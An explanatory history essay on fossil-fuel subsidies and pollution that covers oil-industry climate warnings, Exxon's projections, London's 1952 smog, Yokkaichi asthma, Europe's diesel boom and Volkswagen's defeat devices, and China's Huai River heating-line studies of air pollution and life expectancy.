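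In March 1955 the foundation reprinted Epstein's proposal in a progress report and sent copies to its donors, including companies that later became part of ExxonMobil, Chevron and BP. In April, oil executives complained to the foundation's president, Lauren Hitchcock, that his research was too broad, and one said they had expected the foundation to be "protective". In November the foundation's next progress report described carbon dioxide as "innocuous". The foundation's papers are in the Climate Files archive *DeSmog Investigation*.

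In *Revealed*, John sees the episode as the start of a public relations strategy that the industry later used to deny climate change. The executives certainly wanted research that suited them, but a simpler explanation for the word "innocuous" is that the report was about smog that stung people's eyes, and carbon dioxide was harmless in that context. A history from the American Institute of Physics also describes smog as Epstein's way of finding money for Keeling's work. As DeSmog acknowledges, nothing suggests that the foundation cared about carbon dioxide for its own sake, and nobody knows how closely the trustees read the reports.

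The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, received a much clearer warning in 1968 from the Stanford Research Institute, whose scientists had earlier disputed Arie Haagen-Smit's explanation of smog. Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins reviewed six pollutants for the association. According to the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, they thought that fossil fuels best explained the rise in carbon dioxide and that a large warming could melt the ice caps and raise sea levels. They wrote that the damage "could be severe".

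Robinson and Robbins did no new climate research and described their treatment of carbon dioxide as only a brief review of current thinking. The association therefore learned little beyond what the president's advisers had published three years earlier. But it had commissioned the report, so it can hardly have missed the warning, as the foundation's donors might have missed a sentence in a grant application.

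### Exxon's projections

Exxon did its own research from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared each with what happened afterwards. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade. Between 63 and 83 per cent of them were statistically consistent with the observed warming, depending on the method of counting.

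They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill score = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of forecasting no change)

The error here is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses more weight. If the world warms steadily by 0.20°C per decade and a projection gave 0.16°C, the projection's error is a fifth of the error from forecasting no change, so it scores 80 per cent. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one worse than forecasting no change scores below zero.

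| Projections | Skill score |
|---|---|
| All 16 that Exxon's scientists reported | 67% on average |
| The 12 from models that they built or ran | 72% on average |
| 18 by academic and government scientists | 69% on average |
| Three that James Hansen of NASA gave Congress in 1988 | 38% to 66% |

A model with good physics can still predict the wrong temperature if the modellers misjudged future emissions. Supran and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the extra heat the gases trapped, and the average was again 67 per cent.

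Seven of the 16 projections came from work with a single simple model in 1985, so the 16 were not independent successes. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, greatly overestimated the warming and scored about minus 22 per cent. Projections from the 1990s onwards were easier to get right because the warming was already under way. Still, the scores are good evidence that by the mid-1980s Exxon's scientists understood the problem about as well as anyone.

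ExxonMobil does not dispute that. A spokesman told Scientific American that the company's understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community" and that its researchers had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. This is a fair answer to the charge that the company kept its knowledge secret, since even in Supran and colleagues' sample, five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers.

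It does not address their other charge, that executives publicly contradicted the company's scientists. A 1988 memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the company replied to the 2023 paper before it was published and did not address its details.

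The dispute had begun with a 2017 study in which Supran and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's research with its newspaper advertisements. The company called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and Supran and Oreskes activists. One of its vice-presidents criticised the study's method in a journal article, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Swarup 2020). Supran and Oreskes replied that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had all misled the public. Both have since testified or advised in proceedings against oil companies, which is a reason to check their interpretation, but anyone can compare the 1982 forecasts with temperature records.

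### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending had been. People thought the ending he had given them was more likely, even when it was false, and most did not realise that it had influenced them.

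The same mistake is easy to make with early climate papers, even for specialists. Oreskes and colleagues write that Arrhenius expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, but that is Charney's range from 1979, and Arrhenius's own figure was higher. The error makes the science look more settled in 1896 than it was.

Historians can guard against this by reading whole papers, including the parts that turned out to be wrong. Revelle's remark about a geophysical experiment sounds alarming on its own, but he also estimated that the increase was still small. Historians can also check what other scientists were publishing. Supran and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 14 per cent of papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling. An official who read widely would have found that warming was the more common forecast, but that scientists did not agree on its size.

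A historian who searches a senator's files for carbon dioxide will find mentions of it but miss the thousands of pages about sewage, pesticides and soot that competed for the senator's attention. Counting those pages too would give a better idea of how prominent the warning about carbon dioxide was.

### The subsidies of 1926, 1956 and 1980

When Congress introduced percentage depletion in 1926, Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide had been in print for 30 years. But Ångström's objection to it still seemed strong, and Arrhenius himself had not expected harm, so even a well-informed adviser would have had no good climate argument against the tax break. There is no sign that anyone told the tax committees about carbon dioxide.

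By June 1956, when Congress funded the Interstate highways, Plass had published his calculation and Revelle had spoken to a House subcommittee. The warning had reached Congress, though not the members in charge of roads. Keeling had not yet started measuring carbon dioxide in Hawaii, and Revelle was asking for research rather than fewer cars. Smog was a much stronger reason than climate for Congress to reconsider the highways.

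In 1980, after oil prices had soared the year before, Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation with up to $20 billion to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. Fuel made from coal releases considerably more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. The same act ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, so Congress knew about it. The finding had been published, but Congress did not accept it as grounds for refusing the subsidy.

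The academy's committee reported in 1983, three years after Congress had approved the money. It assessed the problem thoroughly but recommended no immediate change to the country's energy programme. Historians disagree about whether its chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, played down the concerns of other scientists on the committee.

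## Case histories from London, Yokkaichi and Europe's diesel market

Carbon dioxide does its damage over decades, so the members of Congress who voted for synthetic fuels in 1980 could not expect to see it soon. Governments have also favoured fuels that made people ill within days or a few years. The British government made smoky coal easier to buy just before a deadly fog in 1952. Japan promoted an oil industry that gave people in the port of Yokkaichi asthma. European governments encouraged diesel cars to slow climate change, although British scientists had warned that more diesel exhaust would worsen city air.

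### Nutty slack and London's Great Smog

In 1952, seven years after the war, Britain still rationed household coal. According to Heritage Calling (2022), a history website, the government exported hard, high-grade coal to raise money and pay war debts, while households burned cheap coal that contained more sulphur. On 1 December the government took the poorest grade off the ration. This was nutty slack, coal dust mixed with small lumps called nuts. The National Coal Board, which ran the state's mines, had more than a million tons of it to sell, and many people wanted more fuel than their ration allowed.

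Lifting the ration was not strictly a subsidy, because it did not lower anyone's costs. But the government clearly wanted people to burn the coal. It owned the mines and set the ration, and Dialogue Earth's *The truth about London's killer fog* describes official advertising for the coal.

Four days later, in cold, still weather, a layer of warm air trapped London's smoke near the ground. The fog lasted until 9 December. On the 8th, the fuel minister, Geoffrey Lloyd, told Parliament that he had tried nutty slack himself and seen it "burning satisfactorily". In his answer, recorded in Hansard (1952), the official record of debates, he discussed heating and supply but not smoke.

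By 1952, officials had reason to know that coal smoke could kill. A fog in Belgium's industrial Meuse valley had killed 64 people in 1930, and the Donora disaster had happened in 1948. But Londoners had lived with coal fogs for a century, and nobody knew the odds of one this deadly. The European Environment Agency classes a known harm with unknown odds as uncertainty rather than ignorance.

The lower estimate of the deaths comes from Logan's *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*. Logan, chief medical statistician at the General Register Office, attributed about 4,000 deaths to the four days of fog. In the County of London, the inner part of the city, weekly deaths rose from 945 to 2,484. A witness in King's College London's *The Big Smoke* recalls that the scale of the disaster emerged slowly because officials needed time to collect the death returns and had no computers to analyse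 them.

The higher estimate, about 12,000, includes people who died later that winter. Between 21 December and the end of February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same weeks a year earlier. The Ministry of Health blamed influenza for these deaths and attributed none of them to the smog.

Influenza probably caused far fewer than 8,275 deaths. Records from a London medical practice suggest that about 6 per cent of people caught it that winter and about 0.2 per cent of those died. In a city of 8.6 million, that would mean 516,000 cases and about 1,000 deaths. To explain all 8,275 deaths, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice as large a share of them. Adding the deaths that influenza doesn't explain to Logan's 4,000 gives a total of between 11,000 and 12,000.

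The two estimates partly measure different things. Pollution stayed high through January, so some of the later victims may have died from ordinary winter smoke rather than the December fog. The higher estimate also relies on a comparison with a single earlier winter, which had no influenza epidemic. If unusually few people died that winter, the estimate is too high. But 4,000 is almost certainly too low, since people with damaged lungs can take weeks to die.

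Nutty slack can have produced only a small part of the smoke. Lloyd reported in Hansard (1953) that merchants had sold about 170,000 tons nationwide by 2 February, nine weeks after it came off the ration. British households burned more than 30 million tons of coal a year, or over 5 million in an average nine weeks, so nutty slack made up about 3 per cent of household coal. The share was probably lower in the first week, because merchants were behind with their deliveries. Slack smoulders and smokes more than good coal, especially when people bank up a fire overnight. But even if each ton produced three times as much smoke, nutty slack would have accounted for less than a tenth of the smoke from homes, and factories and power stations added more.

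The export policy may have mattered more, because it affected the quality of the coal people burned all winter. But its effect is hard to separate from the weather's, and London would almost certainly have had a serious smog without either policy.

Winston Churchill's government at first treated the disaster as a freak natural event. In February 1953 one member of Parliament asked Lloyd whether lifting the ration had made London's fogs worse. Lloyd replied that he used nutty slack himself and found it helpful in cold weather. Another member, Gerald Nabarro, complained that the fuel contained too much dust and too few nuts. Nabarro later campaigned for the Clean Air Act, which became law on 5 July 1956. It let councils ban smoke from household chimneys in particular areas and provided grants towards new grates. People had years to convert their fires, so the air improved slowly. Another London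 smog killed between 300 and 700 people in December 1962.

### Asthma in Yokkaichi

By 1955 Japan's bombed industries had recovered their pre-war output. That year the Ministry of International Trade and Industry adopted a plan to build up a petrochemical industry, so that Japan would not have to import plastics and other chemicals made from oil. The government supported the new plants with cheap loans, tax relief and former military land.

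At Yokkaichi, companies built a complex around the ruins of a naval fuel works. It included Japan's largest refinery and largest oil-fired power station, according to *Mortality and life expectancy of Yokkaichi Asthma patients, Japan* (Guo, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2008). That paper dates the complex's opening to 1957, while *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?* gives 1959, perhaps because the plants started up one after another. Its Middle Eastern crude oil contained 3 to 4 per cent sulphur. The companies did little to remove it, so the complex emitted more than 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

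Planners could have expected some harm from sulphur dioxide, because investigators had suspected it in the Donora disaster. But the known disasters were short episodes when the weather trapped smoke over a town. There was much less evidence that a steady flow of the gas, with fairly little soot, could give healthy people asthma.

Soon after the plants opened, patients with coughs and asthma attacks began arriving at the local hospital. Researchers at Mie University examined health insurance claims from 13 districts of the city to find out whether this was chance. Yoshida, Morio and Yokoyama (2007) describe the results in *Epidemiology and Environmental Pollution*. In a district far from the complex, about 0.5 per cent of people aged 50 or over saw a doctor for asthma each month. Beside the complex, the rate rose to five or six times its starting level during the study. Asthma was more common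 in districts with more sulphur dioxide.

The worst-affected district was Isozu, which had 2,815 people and lay downwind of the plants in winter. Doctors knew of two asthma patients there before the complex opened and 66 by 1963. Nearly 10 per cent of people aged 50 or over (41 of 430) had asthma, compared with 1 per cent of younger people.

Several findings suggested that the air, rather than some other feature of the district, was causing the asthma. Patients had more attacks in weeks with more sulphur dioxide, and they recovered when they moved away. Most did not react to allergy tests, whereas about 60 per cent of ordinary asthma patients react to house dust. When the hospital put patients in rooms with charcoal filters that removed 98 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, those who had developed asthma after the complex opened improved markedly, but those who had already had it did not. The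 researchers did not report how much each patient smoked, but smoking could hardly explain why so many fell ill at once or got better in filtered air.

In 1965 Yokkaichi began helping with patients' medical bills without first determining the cause of each illness. Doctors could not tell asthma caused by pollution from any other kind, so the city borrowed an approach from the law for survivors of the atomic bombs. That law gave medical aid to people with leukaemia from areas where it had become unusually common, since nobody could tell which cases radiation had caused. To qualify in Yokkaichi, a patient needed to have a listed lung disease and to have lived for three years in a district where the disease had become more common. The national government at first refused to contribute but agreed about a year later, and in 1969 it extended the scheme to other places.

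### The judgment and the charge on sulphur

Nine patients from Isozu sued six of the complex's 13 companies in September 1967. Theirs was one of four famous Japanese pollution suits, and *Litigation and Moral Consciousness in Japan* notes that the other three concerned mercury or cadmium in water. Those metals cause distinctive kinds of poisoning, but the Yokkaichi patients had a common disease and had breathed a mixture of smoke from the six companies.

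The companies could therefore argue that nobody had proved what made any particular plaintiff ill. Yoshida replied in a leading law journal that epidemiological evidence was enough to establish a cause in law. For example, if the district of Isozu would have had two asthma patients without the complex and actually had 66, then 64 of the cases, or 97 per cent, were extra. A patient chosen at random would almost certainly be one of those 64, even though no test could confirm it. Doctors may have missed some earlier cases, but they would have had to miss more than 30 to bring the odds below even.

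On 24 July 1972 Judge Kiyoshi Yonemoto ruled for the patients, two of whom had died. He ordered the companies to pay 88,210,000 yen, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Air polluters to pay damages*, or an average of 9.8 million per patient. The companies were jointly liable, so the patients did not have to trace the smoke to individual chimneys. None of the companies appealed.

Until then, the companies had mainly responded to complaints by building taller chimneys, which lowered pollution next to the plants but spread it over a wider area. In 1972 the prefecture instead limited total emissions of sulphur oxides. Yoshida's team started from the level at which it expected no extra lung disease, an annual average of 0.017 parts per million of sulphur dioxide. It then used a computer to model how smoke spread from about 400 chimneys and work out how much each factory could emit. The aim was to cut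 total emissions by about 80 per cent.

A 1973 national law compensated patients and charged companies according to how much sulphur dioxide they emitted. The charge resembled the tax Arthur Pigou had proposed in 1920, except that the money went to the victims. The charge and the limits gave companies reasons to remove sulphur, switch to natural gas and use less fuel. An American legal assessment, *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage*, argued that other countries should not dismiss the law as a response to a uniquely Japanese tragedy, since researchers had also linked air pollution to lung disease in the United States.

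By the end of the 1970s, the air in Yokkaichi was as clean as in unpolluted areas. Guo and colleagues report no new patients after 1988, but this is partly due to a rule change. *Japanese government punished for air pollution*, by Cheng, reports that the government abolished the designated pollution areas that year. Insurance claims are better evidence of recovery because they do not depend on official recognition. By 1979, they no longer showed a significant difference in new asthma and bronchitis cases between the polluted and unpolluted districts.

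The air became clean too late to help many of the people who were already ill. Guo and colleagues followed 1,232 registered patients and found that they died of asthma at more than 20 times the rate in the surrounding prefecture. Their life expectancy was also about 2 to 8.5 years below the prefecture's average, depending on sex and the year examined. Some of that gap would exist for any group of asthma patients, so it does not measure the effect of the pollution alone.

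### Why European governments favoured diesel

Most European governments taxed diesel less than petrol long before they had a climate policy. Cames and Helmers (2013) explain in *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom* that governments wanted to help road hauliers, who used most of the diesel. They also suspect the oil industry of promoting diesel cars to replace a shrinking market for heating oil.

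In the 1990s climate change gave governments another reason to favour diesel. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. They relied heavily on diesel to meet this target and asked for "no negative measures against diesel-fuelled cars", though the final text was vaguer. European pollution limits were already looser for diesel, and by 2000 a new diesel car could legally emit about three times as much nitrogen oxide as a petrol car.

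British scientists had already described diesel's drawbacks in *Diesel Vehicle Emissions and Urban Air Quality* (1993), a report by the Quality of Urban Air Review Group for the environment department. Diesel cars emitted about twice as much nitrogen oxide as petrol cars with catalytic converters, and far more particulate matter. The group calculated that particulate pollution from road transport would roughly halve by 2005 if diesel's share of cars stayed near its share of sales, about 20 per cent, but would hardly fall if the share rose to 50 per cent. The group also doubted diesel's climate benefit, because soot might help to warm the air.

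The group's chairman, Roy Harrison, urged the government to raise the duty on diesel. The motor industry's trade association called the report alarmist, according to *Diesel cars given a government health warning* (Schoon, 1994). Ministers said they were consulting medical experts. They also said they had already agreed to tighter limits for future diesel cars (Hansard, 1994). That was a reasonable answer as long as the new limits reduced emissions in actual driving.

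Britain taxed diesel and petrol at similar rates, so its main incentive to choose diesel came from the annual car tax. In March 2001 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, replaced a flat rate with one based on carbon dioxide emissions, which generally favoured diesel. Treasury papers obtained for the BBC's *Why officials in Labour government pushed 'dash for diesel'* show that officials told ministers diesel produced more of the pollutants that damage local air, and that the tax needed a diesel supplement to avoid encouraging people to switch to diesel. But they recommended only £10 a year, "so we are not seen to be 'penalising' diesel vehicles".

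### How much the tax breaks increased diesel sales

Diesels made up 22.6 per cent of new cars in western Europe in 1995 and 58 per cent in 2011. In Britain, about one new car in five was a diesel at the start of 1994, but only one in seven in 2000. After the new tax, the share rose to about half, and the number of diesel cars on British roads grew from 3 million in 2000 to 12 million in 2017.

Taxes explain only part of this growth. Diesel engines became quieter and more powerful in the 1990s, and they had always used less fuel. A European diesel car cost about €1,800 more than a petrol one, and a typical driver recovered the difference in about four years, saving roughly €450 a year. In most countries, part of that saving came from cheaper diesel fuel. By contrast, British car tax in 2004 ranged from £55 for the lowest-emitting petrol cars to £165 for the highest-emitting diesels, according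 to Hansard (2004). A difference of at most £110 a year probably persuaded few private buyers by itself. The BBC found that the switch was particularly strong among company fleets.

Helmers and colleagues (2019) calculate that 58 million more cars would have run on petrol if diesel's market share had stayed at its 1995 level. But this assumes that better diesel engines would not have attracted more buyers without political support. The economist Reyer Gerlagh and colleagues estimated only the effect of registration taxes. They found that linking these taxes more closely to carbon dioxide emissions raised diesel's share of new cars by 6.5 percentage points, less than a fifth of the rise from 1995 to 2011. Their figure leaves out the effects of cheaper fuel and looser pollution limits, so the effect of all the policies together was probably between the two estimates.

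### What Volkswagen hid

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had discovered the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

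The basic problem with diesel was public knowledge from 1993, and the failure of the tests was known some years before the Volkswagen scandal. In 2013 Cames and Helmers cited measurements by the European Commission's own research centre, which had found new diesel cars emitting about four times the legal limit on the road. Another set of measurements showed that road emissions had fallen only from 650 to 560 milligrams per kilometre over two decades of tightening limits. But Volkswagen hid its deliberate cheating, so before 2015 officials could still blame the gap between test and road emissions on an unrealistic test.

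Jonson, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars on air quality*, used an atmospheric model to estimate early deaths from diesel car emissions across Europe in 2013. The cars they studied emitted four to seven times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in tests. About 5,000 early deaths a year would not have happened if diesel cars had met their limits on the road, and 7,500 if they had been as clean as petrol cars. Roughly two-thirds of those 7,500 deaths therefore came from emissions above the limits, and a third from emissions that the law allowed. Officials in 2000 could have foreseen the deaths from legal emissions much more easily than the rest. The estimates cover only nitrogen oxides, not the soot that diesel engines emitted directly.

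Other estimates are similar in size. Newswise's *5,000 Deaths Annually From Dieselgate in Europe* cites an earlier study that found about 7,000 deaths. CREA's *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices*, which counts only emissions more than twice the legal limit, gives a total of 124,000 deaths in the European Union and Britain since 2009.

| Estimate | What it measures | Early deaths per year |
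|---|---|---|
| Jonson and colleagues | Emissions above the limits, 2013 | 5,000 |
| Jonson and colleagues | All emissions above those of petrol cars, 2013 | 7,500 |
| Study cited by Newswise | Excess emissions | 7,000 |
| CREA | Emissions more than twice the limit, average since 2009 | About 7,800 |

CREA also expects the total to reach 205,000 by 2040, with a range of 123,000 to 356,000. The campaign group ClientEarth commissioned the report and announced it in *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK* (2025). A campaign group's commission is a reason to check CREA's assumptions, but CREA's yearly average is close to the figures from academic studies.

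### Whether diesel helped the climate

A typical diesel car travels about 35 per cent further on a litre than a similar petrol car, so it needs 74 per cent as much fuel. But a litre of diesel contains about 14 per cent more carbon. Multiplying 0.74 by 1.14 gives 0.84, so the diesel car emits about 16 per cent less carbon dioxide over the same distance.

In practice the gain was smaller, because people bought bigger and more powerful diesel cars. In official tests between 1995 and 2005, the average new diesel emitted 5 to 10 per cent less carbon dioxide than the average new petrol car. By 2010 the difference was 1.5 per cent. This comparison slightly understates diesel's advantage, since many buyers of large diesel cars would otherwise have bought large petrol ones. Gerlagh and colleagues found that the registration taxes reduced the average new car's carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre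 by 1.3 per cent, partly by encouraging diesel.

Cames and Helmers argue that soot wiped out the gain altogether. Soot absorbs sunlight, and they estimate that a gram of it warms the planet as much as 1,275 grams of carbon dioxide over a century. Before 2005 a diesel car could emit 50 milligrams of particles per kilometre, about 61.5 per cent of which was soot:

0.05 g × 0.615 × 1,275 ≈ 39 g of carbon dioxide per kilometre

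That is about three times the 12.8-gram advantage that new diesels had over petrol cars in official tests between 1995 and 2003. But the calculation assumes that every car emitted as much as the law allowed, and it averages two very different estimates of soot's warming effect, 680 and 1,870. With the lower estimate and half the permitted emissions, the soot is equivalent to only about 10 grams, which leaves diesel with a slight advantage. Particle filters later removed most of the soot, but by then the difference in carbon dioxide had almost disappeared.

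The climate gain was therefore small at best and may have been negative. Japan moved away from diesel, which fell to 1.4 per cent of its cars by 2010, while its manufacturers developed petrol-electric hybrids and cut the average emissions of new cars faster than Europe did. In one comparison, hybrids emitted about 30 per cent less carbon dioxide than similar petrol cars, twice the saving from diesel, without the extra nitrogen oxides. Hybrids had been on sale in Japan since 1997, so European officials could have known of them when they wrote the carbon-based taxes, though they could not have been sure many drivers would buy them.

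After the scandal, the European Union introduced emissions tests on real roads. Britain raised the first-year tax on new diesels that did not meet the latest standard, according to the accountants Johnston Carmichael. By 2024 diesel's share of new cars in the European Union had fallen to about 12 per cent. But older diesels stayed on the road because cars in western Europe last about 16 years. Britain had still not fined manufacturers or forced them to recall cars by 2025, according to Environmental Health News' *Dieselgate-linked vehicle pollution blamed for thousands of UK deaths*.

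### What three chosen cases can prove

Three cases can disprove a general claim. The Treasury's £10 supplement is evidence against the claim that governments encourage pollution only when they do not know about it. Yokkaichi shows that harm from ordinary air pollution is not too diffuse to prove in court or charge for.

These cases cannot show how often such policies go wrong, because people remember London, Yokkaichi and diesel for the harm that followed. Governments must also have supported many industries that were suspected of causing harm but turned out to be fairly safe, and historians have less reason to write about those. A fair test of whether officials should have listened to a warning would include those false alarms.

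The cases also don't reliably measure how much harm a policy added. Nutty slack came off the ration days before thousands of people died, but it probably caused few of the deaths. The Yokkaichi research shows convincingly that the plants caused asthma, but not whether companies would have built them without the state's help. To measure a policy's effect, researchers need to compare similar people who lived with and without it, as they later did with China's free coal for winter heating.

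## Natural experiments on heating coal, highways and power plants

The ideal way to measure a subsidy's effects would be to give it to some towns at random and withhold it from others. No government has done this with coal or roads, but China's came close by accident when it gave free heating coal to cities north of a river and none to cities south of it. Economists call this a natural experiment because a rule or accident exposed similar people to different conditions.

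### China's heating line

In the 1950s the Chinese government wanted to heat homes and offices in winter but could not afford to do so nationwide. Feng writes in *Three-year cut to life expectancy from coal heating* that Premier Zhou Enlai drew a line along the Huai River and the Qinling mountains, roughly where the average January temperature is 0°C. North of the line, the government supplied free or very cheap coal for boilers that heated whole buildings and districts. It greatly expanded these systems around 1980 and still subsidises them. Southerners get no such help and rely on electric heaters and blankets.

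The London smog of 1952 showed that coal smoke could kill within days, but researchers did not produce good evidence on how breathing it for decades affects lifespan until much later.

A simple comparison of northern and southern China is misleading about the harm from coal smoke, because the far north and far south also differ in climate, diet and many other things that affect health. In the 1990s northerners lived to 75.5 on average and southerners to 74.0, although northern air was much dirtier.

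### How regression discontinuity works

People who live just north of the river should be much like people who live just south of it. Climate and diet change gradually from south to north, but the coal subsidy starts abruptly at the river. If life expectancy also drops abruptly there, the subsidy is the most likely reason.

Regression discontinuity is a method for measuring such a drop. The researcher fits one line to the places south of the boundary and another to the places north of it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the boundary itself:

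life expectancy = *a* + *b* × *D* + *N* × (*J* + *c* × *D*)

*D* is a place's distance north of the river in degrees of latitude, and is negative for places to the south. *N* is 1 for places north of the river and 0 for the rest. In the south, the second half of the equation disappears, leaving a line with slope *b* that reaches *a* at the river. In the north, the line starts at *a* + *J*, and *c* allows a different slope. *J* is therefore the jump at the river, which the researcher wants to know.

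Suppose the southern line rises by 0.2 years per degree and reaches 77 years at the river. People in a town three degrees south of the river then have an expected lifespan of 76.4 years. If the northern line starts at 74 years, *J* is −3, so people just north of the river die three years earlier than the southern pattern would predict.

This works only if nothing else that affects lifespan changes abruptly at the river. There is some reason to think nothing does. The river cuts through several provinces rather than marking a border between them, so a provincial health policy would normally apply on both banks. The researcher must also choose the right shape for the lines, which turned out to be the main difficulty.

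### The first estimate

Chen, Ebenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence on the Impact of Sustained Exposure to Air Pollution*, used this method with about 500,000 deaths that Chinese health officials recorded between 1991 and 2000. They had usable figures for 125 places. They measured pollution as total suspended particulates, which include coarser dust than PM10. They fitted a cubic curve, which can bend twice, instead of straight lines, and adjusted for temperature, education and several other differences between places.

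Just north of the river, particulate levels were 184 micrograms per cubic metre higher and life expectancy was 5.5 years lower than just south of it. The data were reasonably consistent with a loss of anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 years (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Nearly all the extra deaths were from heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and other lung diseases, as expected if dirty air was the cause. Levels of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides were about the same on both sides, perhaps because gases travel further, so the particles were probably responsible.

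Most of the arithmetic is consistent. Chen and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.0 years for every 100 micrograms, so 184 micrograms corresponds to a loss of 5.5 years. They also described particulates as 55 per cent higher in the north, but 184 is only 52 per cent of the southern average of 355. The 55 per cent matches the simple difference between the northern and southern averages, which was 197.

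Their most widely quoted figure was a loss of more than 2.5 billion years of life, or five years for each of 500 million northerners. This is much less reliable than the estimate at the river, because regression discontinuity measures the effect only at the boundary. Cities hundreds of miles further north would need heating under any policy, and without the subsidy many of their residents would presumably have burned coal in their own stoves.

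### The objection to curved lines

Gelman and Zelizer (2015) pointed out in *Evidence on the deleterious impact of sustained use of polynomial regression* that the result depended heavily on the curve. With the cubic, the loss was 5.5 years and the standard error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted the estimate, was 2.4. With a straight line, the same data gave a loss of 1.6 years, which is smaller than its standard error of 1.7 and so could easily be due to chance.

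A fitted curve can produce a jump at the river because it also has to follow places at the far ends of the country. Here the curve climbed steeply with latitude close to the river on both sides, so it had to drop sharply at the river to stay near the data. A few unusual places far away could change the size of that drop. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, noticed one northern place with a life expectancy of 91. The fitted model implies that it would have been 96 without the government's coal.

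Gelman and Zelizer used an experiment with a known answer to show how badly curves can mislead. Researchers had sent mailings to randomly chosen Americans to encourage them to vote, which raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. Another team had then created an artificial boundary at age 55 by deleting some of the records, so that everyone remaining who was 55 or over had one treatment and everyone younger had the other. A curve fitted to the remaining data gave roughly the right answer. Gelman and Zelizer repeated the exercise with the boundary at every age from 40 to 70. The estimates varied widely and were badly wrong at 43, 46 and 66, which showed that the good result at 55 had been mostly luck.

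They did not argue that the straight line was correct or that particles were harmless. Chen and colleagues had a reasonable ground for preferring the cubic, which fitted the data better. But the places in the study differed in many ways unrelated to their distance from the river, and no choice of curve could correct for that.

### The second estimate

Two members of the first team revisited the question with new colleagues and better data in *New Evidence on the Impact of Sustained Exposure to Air Pollution* (Ebenstein, Fan and colleagues, 2017). They studied deaths in 154 places from 2004 to 2012. By then the Chinese system for recording deaths covered about 73 million people, roughly eight times as many as in the 1990s. They also measured PM10, which is more relevant to health than total dust.

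They replaced the cubic curve with local linear regression as their main method. This fits a straight line on each side of the river, using only places within a certain distance and giving the nearest ones the most weight, so cities at the far ends of the country no longer affect the fit.

PM10 was 41.7 micrograms per cubic metre higher just north of the river (95 per cent interval 16.4 to 67.0), an increase of 46 per cent over the southern average. Life expectancy was 3.1 years lower (1.3 to 4.9). Ebenstein and colleagues then estimated the loss from each extra 10 micrograms by dividing one jump by the other:

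loss per 10 micrograms = jump in life expectancy ÷ (jump in PM10 ÷ 10)

Ebenstein and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.64 years of life expectancy (0.21 to 1.07) for every 10 micrograms of PM10. Dividing 3.1 by 4.17 gives 0.74 instead, because they estimated the jump in PM10 from places up to 9.3 degrees from the river, but the jump in life expectancy only from places within 5.9 degrees. For the ratio they used the narrower band for both. The jump in PM10 within that band must have been about 48 micrograms, since 3.1 divided by 4.8 is roughly 0.64.

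The two studies agree surprisingly well on how harmful the particles are. At Chinese monitoring stations, PM10 made up about 45 per cent of total particulates by weight. The first study's loss of 3.0 years per 100 micrograms of total particulates therefore equals 3.0 years per 45 micrograms of PM10, or about 0.66 years per 10. By the same conversion, PM10 jumped by about 84 micrograms at the river in the first study, twice as much as in the second. So falling pollution could explain why the loss shrank from 5.5 years in the first study to 3.1 in the second. However, the studies don't confirm each other independently, because anything else that shortens lives just north of the river would affect both.

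Ebenstein and colleagues also tested their results by moving the boundary north and south in one-degree steps, up to five degrees each way, and looking for jumps in pollution and life expectancy. Neither changed by more than chance could readily explain except at the real boundary. Deaths from causes unrelated to air pollution did not rise significantly there. Migration could have distorted the results if people had breathed northern air for years and then died elsewhere, but 98.5 per cent of recorded deaths were of people registered where they died, and the average person in the 2005 census had spent 97 per cent of their life in their home district.

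### How much doubt remains

The second study's result still depends on the method, but less than the first study's. The table's intervals are approximate where they come from published standard errors.

| Data and method | Loss of life expectancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s, cubic curve | 5.5 years | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| 1990s, straight line | 1.6 years | −1.7 to 4.9 |
| 2004–2012, local linear regression | 3.1 years | 1.3 to 4.9 |
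| 2004–2012, local linear, after removing the effect of other known differences | 2.0 years | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| 2004–2012, cubic curve | 2.4 years | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| 2004–2012, one straight line on each side across the whole country | 1.2 years | −0.6 to 2.9 |

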